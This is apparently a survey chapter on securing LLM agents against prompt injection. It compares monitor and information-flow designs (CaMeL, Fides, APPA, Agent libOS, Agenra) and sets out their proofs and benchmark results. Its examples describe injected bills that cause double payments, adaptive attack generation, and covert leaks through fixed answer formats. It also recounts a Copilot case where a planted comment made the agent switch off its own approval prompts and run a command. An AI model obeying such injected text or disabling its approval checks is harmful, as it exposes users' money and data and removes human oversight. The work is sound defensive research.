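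Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks also halves the share of tasks it completes in AgentDojo's banking setting. CaMeL therefore gets its best usefulness scores in a configuration without its full protection. An agent written in Garby and colleagues' own language, with its flow rules always on, completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policies, and attackers succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. CaMeL is also slow. *ToolFence* (2026), which tested it with the same model in both roles, attributes this partly to the length of the programs the planner has to write.

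Debenedetti and colleagues do not claim to have solved prompt injection. In the passages Willison quotes, they acknowledge that users must write and maintain the policies and may tire of approval requests.

### Can testing replace proof?

The best argument for relying on tests begins with the people who handle secrets. Nobody has specified the Security Watch Officer or proved her correct. She is trusted because investigators looked into her past and her record is good. A planner also exercises judgement, so perhaps its record should count in the same way. Tests also cover the whole system, including mistakes in its specification. Garby and colleagues, for instance, learned of their two successful attacks from the benchmark, not from their theorem. Models have also improved. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL.

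A perfect score doesn't rule out successful attacks. With no successes in 949 cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate extends to 0.4%. At that rate, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails can expect four successes. This calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble those in the benchmark, but a real attacker looks for ones that work. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security for this reason. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's score as general robustness, and point to a large public competition in which attackers beat every frontier model they faced.

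*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference an adaptive attacker makes. Its program gives a language model a list of earlier injections and how often each succeeded. The model works out why some failed and writes a new one, and the program repeats this six times for each target. The program needs no knowledge of the agent's internals. PIGuard, a filter that looks for injected instructions, stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks on an agent that ran the older model GPT-4o-mini, but the adapted attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time.

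The result also depends on how precise the user's request is. With no defence, the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user left the action to outside content, as in "do all the tasks on my TODO list" at some web address, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two groups of more precise requests. A planner that tests well on precise requests may therefore do badly when users make less precise ones.

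In Ma and colleagues' comparison of ten defences, CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most for four of the five models. They explain that rewording an injection does not help an attacker against a system that tracks where data came from, as long as the system's policies are right. CaMeL's protection against such attacks depends more on its structure than on the planner behaving correctly.

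The comparison with the officer also has a weakness. If one officer is tricked, her colleagues may not be, and she can learn from the mistake. Every copy of a planner has the same parameters, so a text that works against one user's agent may well work against thousands of others. The prospect of prison does not deter a planner either. A 2025 paper on design patterns, as quoted in Conffab's *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, concludes that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer "meaningful and reliable safety guarantees" while they and their defences rely on current models.

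A proof can cover a planner's surroundings even when it cannot cover the planner. Dongol proved that every plan is relatively secure if, at the first untrusted read, a monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof requires, among other things, that the monitor see every call, that each injection make only one call, and that the times when the model obeys injections be fixed in advance. Under those conditions, the result holds however the model interprets the text, a claim that no number of tests could support. But an agent under this rule cannot reply to an email after reading it if an injection could call the tool that sends replies.

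The definition behind such a proof needs as much scrutiny as the Bell–LaPadula definition did. Dongol points out that a monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure. An agent whose task is to tell outsiders whether a guess at a secret is correct is also relatively secure, even if an injection makes it send the whole secret. It meets the definition because, for any two possible secrets, its answer to some guess would have distinguished them anyway.

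Tests are a poor substitute for proof with an ordinary agent's planner, because an attacker chooses part of what the planner reads. They are much more informative for a shielded planner. If its input contains only honest requests and accurate tool descriptions, a tester can sample typical requests and estimate how often the program is wrong, much as engineers test a compiler. Developers can then concentrate their proofs on the interpreter, which is ordinary software with a specification.

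Tests of a shielded planner would still tend to miss a Trojan horse. Someone who tampered with the model's training might teach it to write a leaking program whenever a request contains a rare phrase, which a tester would be unlikely to try. CaMeL's policies would catch some of these programs, since they apply to every call the planner writes. But if the planner wrote the attacker's address directly into the program, the address would not derive from untrusted data, and a policy that checked only for untrusted origins would allow the program to send the message. By contrast, *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) excludes the model's output from the trusted base.

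## Can the planner be kept outside the trusted base?

A planner can stay outside the trusted base if a monitor checks every tool call and blocks whatever the policy forbids, no matter what the model writes. The star-property confined the officer's text editor in the same way. CaMeL hides hostile text from its planner but depends on the planner to write a suitable program. Fides, APPA and Agent libOS assume that the planner may obey hostile text and rely on a monitor to prevent the harm.

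These monitors also need exceptions, because an agent often has to send something after reading private or untrusted data. Whoever grants the exceptions does part of the downgrader's old job.

### Labels on what the planner has read

Fides, which Manuel Costa and colleagues presented in 2025, labels messages and tool results by confidentiality and integrity. Dongol summarises its rule as allowing a call only if the decision to make it rests on trusted input. A planner that has read a stranger's email could therefore no longer make such calls. To avoid this, Fides can keep the email in a variable that the planner cannot see and let a quarantined model answer questions about it, much as in Willison's dual-model pattern. Dongol notes that the protection is incomplete because Fides does not account for implicit flows, such as when a hidden answer determines whether the agent sends a 1 or a 0.

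Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, put one label on everything the planner has read. APPA stands for Agentic Permissions Policy Algebra. Its label is a pair (R, t), where R is the set of people who may receive the information and t is a trust level, such as "trusted" or "suspicious". When the planner reads something labelled (R′, t′), its own label becomes

(R, t) ∧ (R′, t′) = (R ∩ R′, min(t, t′)).

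In one of their test tasks, the agent has to confirm that an employee's record is on file and then email a routine update to the whole company. Suppose the planner starts with the label ({HR, other staff}, trusted), and only HR may read the record. Reading the record changes the planner's label to ({HR}, trusted). The monitor then blocks the update because other staff are no longer in the set, even though the update has nothing to do with the record. The monitor has to be this strict because a hostile model could work part of the record into anything it writes afterwards.

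Reading can only narrow the label, so an agent that reads widely soon loses the ability to act. ADEPT-50 had the same over-classification problem.

Many tools come without labels. APPA marks their results as unknown and lets the agent continue until a call depends on the missing label. A registered program called a *cast* then supplies one, up to a ceiling fixed in advance. If no cast applies, the monitor refuses the call. The ceiling limits the damage from a faulty cast, but a label that is too permissive can still let a forbidden call through.

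Agent libOS, which Zhang designed for long-running agents that can acquire new tools, also combines labels cautiously. It keeps the highest sensitivity and the lowest integrity of all the data involved, even when the model seems not to have used some of it.

### The check before a call

A monitor that checks only what the planner has already read can miss a leak within a single call. One of the APPA test tools reads a confidential finance record and emails it outside the company in one step. If the planner's label still allows external readers, a check against that label would permit the call, and the monitor would detect the confidential record only after the email was sent.

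APPA therefore works out the label that the planner would have *after* the call. The tool's contract declares what the tool will read, so the monitor can compute

({internal, external}, trusted) ∧ ({internal}, trusted) = ({internal}, trusted).

The recipient is external, so the monitor blocks the call before the tool reads anything. The monitor can also require a minimum trust level, or that the agent has already completed another step, such as logging a legal clearance.

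This check relies on the tool's contract being accurate. If a contract wrongly stated that the tool reads public files, the monitor would allow the email. APPA also examines each result before the planner sees it, but by then the email has already been sent.

Agent libOS makes two separate decisions about a call that sends data out:

- *May this process perform this operation?* The process needs a permission for the resource, and the operation must fall within the limits of the current task and its budget. If the policy also requires a person's approval, the process needs that too.
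- *May this data go to this destination?* The system's owner keeps a register of destinations and the sensitivity each may receive. The model cannot declare a destination trusted.

The answer to both questions must be "yes." An agent with permission to push code to a shared repository is still not allowed to push a file containing a secret there unless the repository is cleared for that secret or someone releases the file.

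### Ways to release information

Once APPA has blocked a message because the planner's label is too narrow, further reading cannot help, because reading never widens a label. The message can go out only if a trusted part of the system makes an exception or supplies a cleaned version of the data. The agent can avoid such a block by having a separate copy of itself read the data.

An exception is called a *ruling*. The monitor presents the exact call to an authority, which may be a fixed rule, a person or a second language model. A *mandate* written in advance limits what each authority may approve. The ruling covers only that call and leaves the planner's label unchanged, so the next message needs its own ruling. A registered *sanitiser* produces cleaned versions, for example by removing personal details from a file.

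The separate copy, called a *child branch*, starts with its parent's label and reads the sensitive or untrusted data itself. It can then return an answer in a format the parent fixed beforehand. In the HR task, a child could read the employee's record and return only "true" or "false". The format may include numbers within a range and choices from a list, but no free text. The system discards the child's transcript, but the effects of the child's tool use remain.

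A hostile child can still send a message through such a format. Kravchenko and colleagues describe a child that reads a public issue tracker and returns a ticket number, a severity and a component. If ticket numbers have four digits and there are four severities and eight components, the child can choose among 10,000 × 4 × 8 = 320,000 answers, which is about 18 bits. It can also give a false answer in the correct format. Checking the format therefore does not by itself make an answer trusted or public. The people who set up the system must decide the answer's label, and if they give it a wider set of readers than the child had, they have authorised a downgrade.

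In Agent libOS, if a destination's clearance is too low, a person can approve a one-time release of data to it, provided the owner's rules allow exceptions for that destination. The release specifies the process, the destination, the exact data (including the versions of its sources) and a deadline. The source keeps its label, and the release cannot make unreliable data count as reliable. Permanently lowering an object's label requires a separate permission, which the model's standard memory tools cannot request.

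Exact approval stops an injection from using the user's approval for a different message, but a small leak remains in Dongol's model. Suppose the user has approved a reply, and a hostile model tries to send a secret just before the agent sends that reply. The monitor allows the attempt only if the secret and the reply are identical, and the message then arrives one step early. An attacker who can time the messages learns whether the secret matched the reply.

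### Test results

Kravchenko and colleagues tested APPA with GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They left out AgentDojo because Luna obeyed none of the injections in 160 undefended runs in the benchmark's office workspace, so a perfect score would not have shown whether the monitor worked. They instead used AgentThreatBench, which has 24 tasks involving poisoned memory, hijacked agents and data theft, and Bench-Corp, their own set of 20 multi-step office tasks. Both use fixed checks on what the agent sent or changed.

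They ran each task five times with an ordinary prompt and five times with one that encouraged the agent to take shortcuts and follow instructions it found in data. They tested Fides with and without its hiding of untrusted results. Each table cell gives the range across the three models, first for completed tasks and then for successful attacks.

| Benchmark and prompt | APPA | Fides without hiding | Fides with hiding |
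|---|---|---|---|
| AgentThreatBench, ordinary | 64.2–75.8%; 0% | 55.8–72.5%; 0–0.8% | 26.7–65.8%; 0–3.3% |
| AgentThreatBench, encouraging | 69.2–76.7%; 0% | 60.8–74.2%; 25.0–30.8% | 24.2–74.2%; 5.0–25.0% |
| Bench-Corp, ordinary | 87–90%; 0% | 41–42%; 30–34% | 36–46%; 27–35% |
| Bench-Corp, encouraging | 89–91%; 0% | 36–45%; 26–35% | 38–43%; 29–31% |

The comparison is weak evidence against Fides. The APPA team chose the Fides policies, and those policies did not express several things that Bench-Corp tests, such as exact recipients, the order of steps and one-time releases. Kravchenko and colleagues say the results apply only to these configurations.

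APPA let through no attacks in 1,320 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true attack success rate would be 0 to 0.3%. But the runs repeat only 44 task designs, and if each design counts once, the interval is 0 to 8%. Adaptive attackers have also broken many defences that were reported to stop almost all attacks.

Most of APPA's usefulness comes from its ways around a refusal. With Luna, the agent completed 88% of the Bench-Corp tasks. It completed 56.5% without child branches, and 35% without the list of remedies that the monitor offers after a refusal. No attack succeeded with either one removed, so the monitor could keep the agent safe on these tests without these exceptions.

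The results for Agent libOS provide less evidence about attacks. Zhang first ran 33 tasks with scripted actions instead of a model, which tests whether the monitor applies its rules. All 33 succeeded, and the monitor allowed no unauthorised effects and refused no permitted ones. Zhang then ran a real model 42 times. All 12 runs of longer workflows were safe and useful. The other 30 compared two ways of showing tools to the model, and 13 of 15 runs were fully correct with each. Zhang presents these figures as a description of one configuration, not as an estimate of how often such agents fail.

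### Withdrawing tools after the first untrusted read

Dongol calls a monitor that withdraws tools at the first untrusted read a *fence*. His theorem that an agent with a fence is relatively secure, so that injections add no new leaks, holds for every plan and every injected text under these conditions:

- A trusted planner fixes the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a trusted interpreter runs it.
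- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor withdraws every tool that an injection could call, and nothing restores them later.
- Each injection causes a single call.
- The moments at which the model obeys do not depend on secrets or on the monitor's responses.
- The attacker sees the content and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the monitor's refusals.
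- The run comes to an end. For an agent that runs forever, the model must not go on obeying injections forever.

The argument compares the two agents step by step. Suppose the model follows an instruction in an email to fetch a web address that contains the user's account number. The fence has already withdrawn the fetching tool, so the monitor refuses the call. The refusal changes neither what the attacker can see nor the monitor's state. The reference agent can wait during this step, and both agents then continue with the same plan. Every run of the real agent therefore has a matching run of the reference agent that sends the same messages. The proof assistant Isabelle checked the theorem.

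The first condition matters most for whether the planner can be kept outside the trusted base. The theorem holds even if the model that reads emails is hostile, but it requires the planner that wrote the plan to be trusted.

The timing of the withdrawal matters too. Suppose the plan itself asks the monitor to withdraw the sending tool:

- If the agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then withdraws the tool, an injection can send the secret in between.
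- If it withdraws the tool after the email but before the secret, an injection can still send private data left in memory from an earlier session.
- If it withdraws the tool before reading the email, no injected message can get out.

An agent that handles one email after another needs its tools restored for each one. If the monitor restores them while the previous email is still in the model's context, an injection in that email can make the model misuse them. Before restoring them, the system must start a fresh session that keeps nothing from the previous email.

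### Paying a listed biller twice

A payment can harm the user without revealing a secret, so *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026) applies the same comparison to actions. Roughly, an agent has *relative integrity* if any sequence of actions an attacker can make it take is one the reference agent could also take, given the same trusted inputs and some untrusted text.

His banking example comes from AgentDojo. A user asks the agent to pay a bill that contains an instruction to pay the attacker as well. The extra transfer reveals nothing the attacker did not already know, so the agent is relatively secure. It lacks relative integrity because it makes two payments, while the reference agent makes at most one whatever the bill contains.

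Dongol proves that his theorem extends to integrity, and a fence on the payment tool would stop the second payment. But it would also stop the payment the user wanted, because the agent has to read the bill before it can pay.

A list of permitted payees is less restrictive. It stops every injected payment to an account that is not on the list, including the one in the benchmark. It does not limit how often a payee is paid, so an injection can still pay a listed biller a second time. Suppose a power company is on the list and the user asks the agent to pay its £90 bill. If the bill also contains the instruction "pay this amount again" and the agent follows it, the monitor allows both payments because the company is a permitted payee.

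Relative integrity has the opposite limitation. If the bill names the attacker as the payee, the reference agent pays him too, so the payment satisfies the definition. The weakness is in the plan, which uses whatever payee the bill names. A payee list would catch this case.

To prevent a second payment, the monitor has to count. This is harder than it sounds, because a payment may go through even if the confirmation gets lost:

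- APPA can forbid a payment if an earlier one succeeded. But its log includes only successes that the tool reported, so after a lost confirmation it could allow a second payment.
- Agent libOS records the outcome as unknown and does not automatically repeat the call.
- Agenra, a policy language with a verified monitor, deducts each payment from a quota before the tool runs, even if the payment then fails.

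Agent libOS and Agenra risk leaving a bill unpaid to avoid paying it twice. A limit on the number of payments also does not control *which* payment uses it up. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor allows only one message, and an injected message goes out first, so the monitor refuses the user's own reply.

### What a verified core covers

The designers of Agenra, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, wrote the part that authorises calls in Lean and proved properties of the code that actually runs. Their main example is an agent that has to send the public parts of a confidential report to Alice, once. Before each call, the core checks four things:

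- The data has a low enough sensitivity for the destination.
- The text came from the approved sanitiser.
- The address is the one that a designated directory returned for Alice.
- Both the user's quota and the application's quota still allow a message.

The agent may propose any call, but the core blocks any that would send the raw report, use another address or send a second copy.

Much of the proof concerns changes to permissions, which can have unexpected effects. Suppose a task may delete files A and B once each. The monitor searches its permissions in order. The first allows one deletion of B, and the second allows one deletion of A. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent deletes A, the monitor uses up the first permission and no remaining permission covers B, so the agent can't finish the legitimate task. It can, however, use the second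 permission to delete A again, which the task forbids.

Agenra can certify that a change preserves every legitimate sequence of calls. Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 test changes, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved these sequences and none of the other 30. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising the quota for Alice's report from one message to two preserves every legitimate sequence but also allows a second message.

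Several parts stay outside the proof:

- The Python code that translates the policy, passes calls to the core and runs the tools.
- The Lean compiler and run-time system.
- The declarations of what each tool does and how sensitive its data is.
- The sanitisers, scanners and human reviewers.
- The interpretation of the user's request as a set of rules.

If an attacker takes over the directory, for instance, the core will follow its rule correctly and approve a message to the wrong address. The proof of the Message Flow Modulator had the same limit with its list of forbidden phrases.

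### Which parts now do the downgrader's work?

Neither APPA nor Agent libOS lists the planner in its trusted base. APPA's stated base consists of the monitor, the tool contracts and other settings, the authorities, and the registered sanitisers, validators and casts. Agent libOS's is larger and includes the Python interpreter, the database, the operating system, and the human operator when she approves something. If the owner uses its desktop interface, the base also includes that software and the packages it depends on.

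Not every trusted part is a downgrader. The table compares the parts of these designs with their closest counterparts in older systems.

| Part | Closest older counterpart | What an error could let out |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Security kernel | Anything the agent can reach |
| Tool contracts and source labels | Labels on files | Any data with the wrong label |
| Cast | Clerk who classifies unmarked papers | Data from that source, up to the cast's ceiling |
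| Sanitiser | Sanitisation program | Whatever it fails to remove |
| Rule that widens a child's answer | Guard with fixed formats | As much as the format can hold |
| Authority or human approver | Security Watch Officer | Each call approved by mistake |

Sanitisers are closest to the old downgrader, because they take in confidential data and produce output with a lower label. In Agenra, a sanitiser's output becomes Public because the application's developers declared it Public, and Shivakumar and colleagues warn that changing a label does not remove secret content. Their first version required only that text come from the sanitiser, so it accepted an attacker's text that the agent had passed through the sanitiser. They needed a second rule requiring the sanitiser's input to be the report.

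Some sanitisers are meant to remove instructions instead of secrets. Dongol shows that an agent is relatively secure if the model never finds an instruction in the sanitised text. This condition depends on the model as well as the sanitiser, since a model that treated every text as an instruction would defeat any sanitiser. A designer who relies on such a sanitiser for free text therefore puts the model's behaviour back in the trusted base.

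Using a language model as an authority, which APPA permits, does the same. Dongol's evidence comes from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts that tell a model to grant access only to someone who gives a secret code. The text "[correct password]" opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes. He selected these accounts because the text worked on them, so they do not show how common the weakness is. The fix is to compare the codes in ordinary software. Where a decision requires judgement instead of a comparison, APPA's mandates at least limit what a deceived model can approve.

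### Human approval as an exemption

A human approver can permit calls the monitor would otherwise refuse, and the monitor does not check the approver's judgement. In Agenra, it checks only that an unused approval exists for that exact call.

Binding each approval to one call reduces the harm from a mistake but increases the number of requests. If an agent sends 30 messages a day that each need a release, its user must read 30 requests. Willison had already predicted that users would click "OK" without reading. Kravchenko and colleagues leave approval fatigue to future work, so APPA's scores do not measure how well people would make these decisions all day. Agent libOS can let a user answer "always allow" when an agent asks permission to perform an operation. This saves her from further requests but turns a single decision into a standing exemption, although a release of sensitive data still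 needs its own approval.

An agent may also be able to turn off the approval requests. Dongol analyses a 2025 flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that asked the user before running a command but not before editing files in her project. One of those files held the setting that controlled the requests. A comment planted in the source code contained instructions to change the setting and then run a command, and the agent did both without asking. The published attack only opened a calculator, but the same steps could have run a harmful program. Later versions of the editor ask the user before the agent changes the project's settings files, and she has to turn on automatic approval herself.
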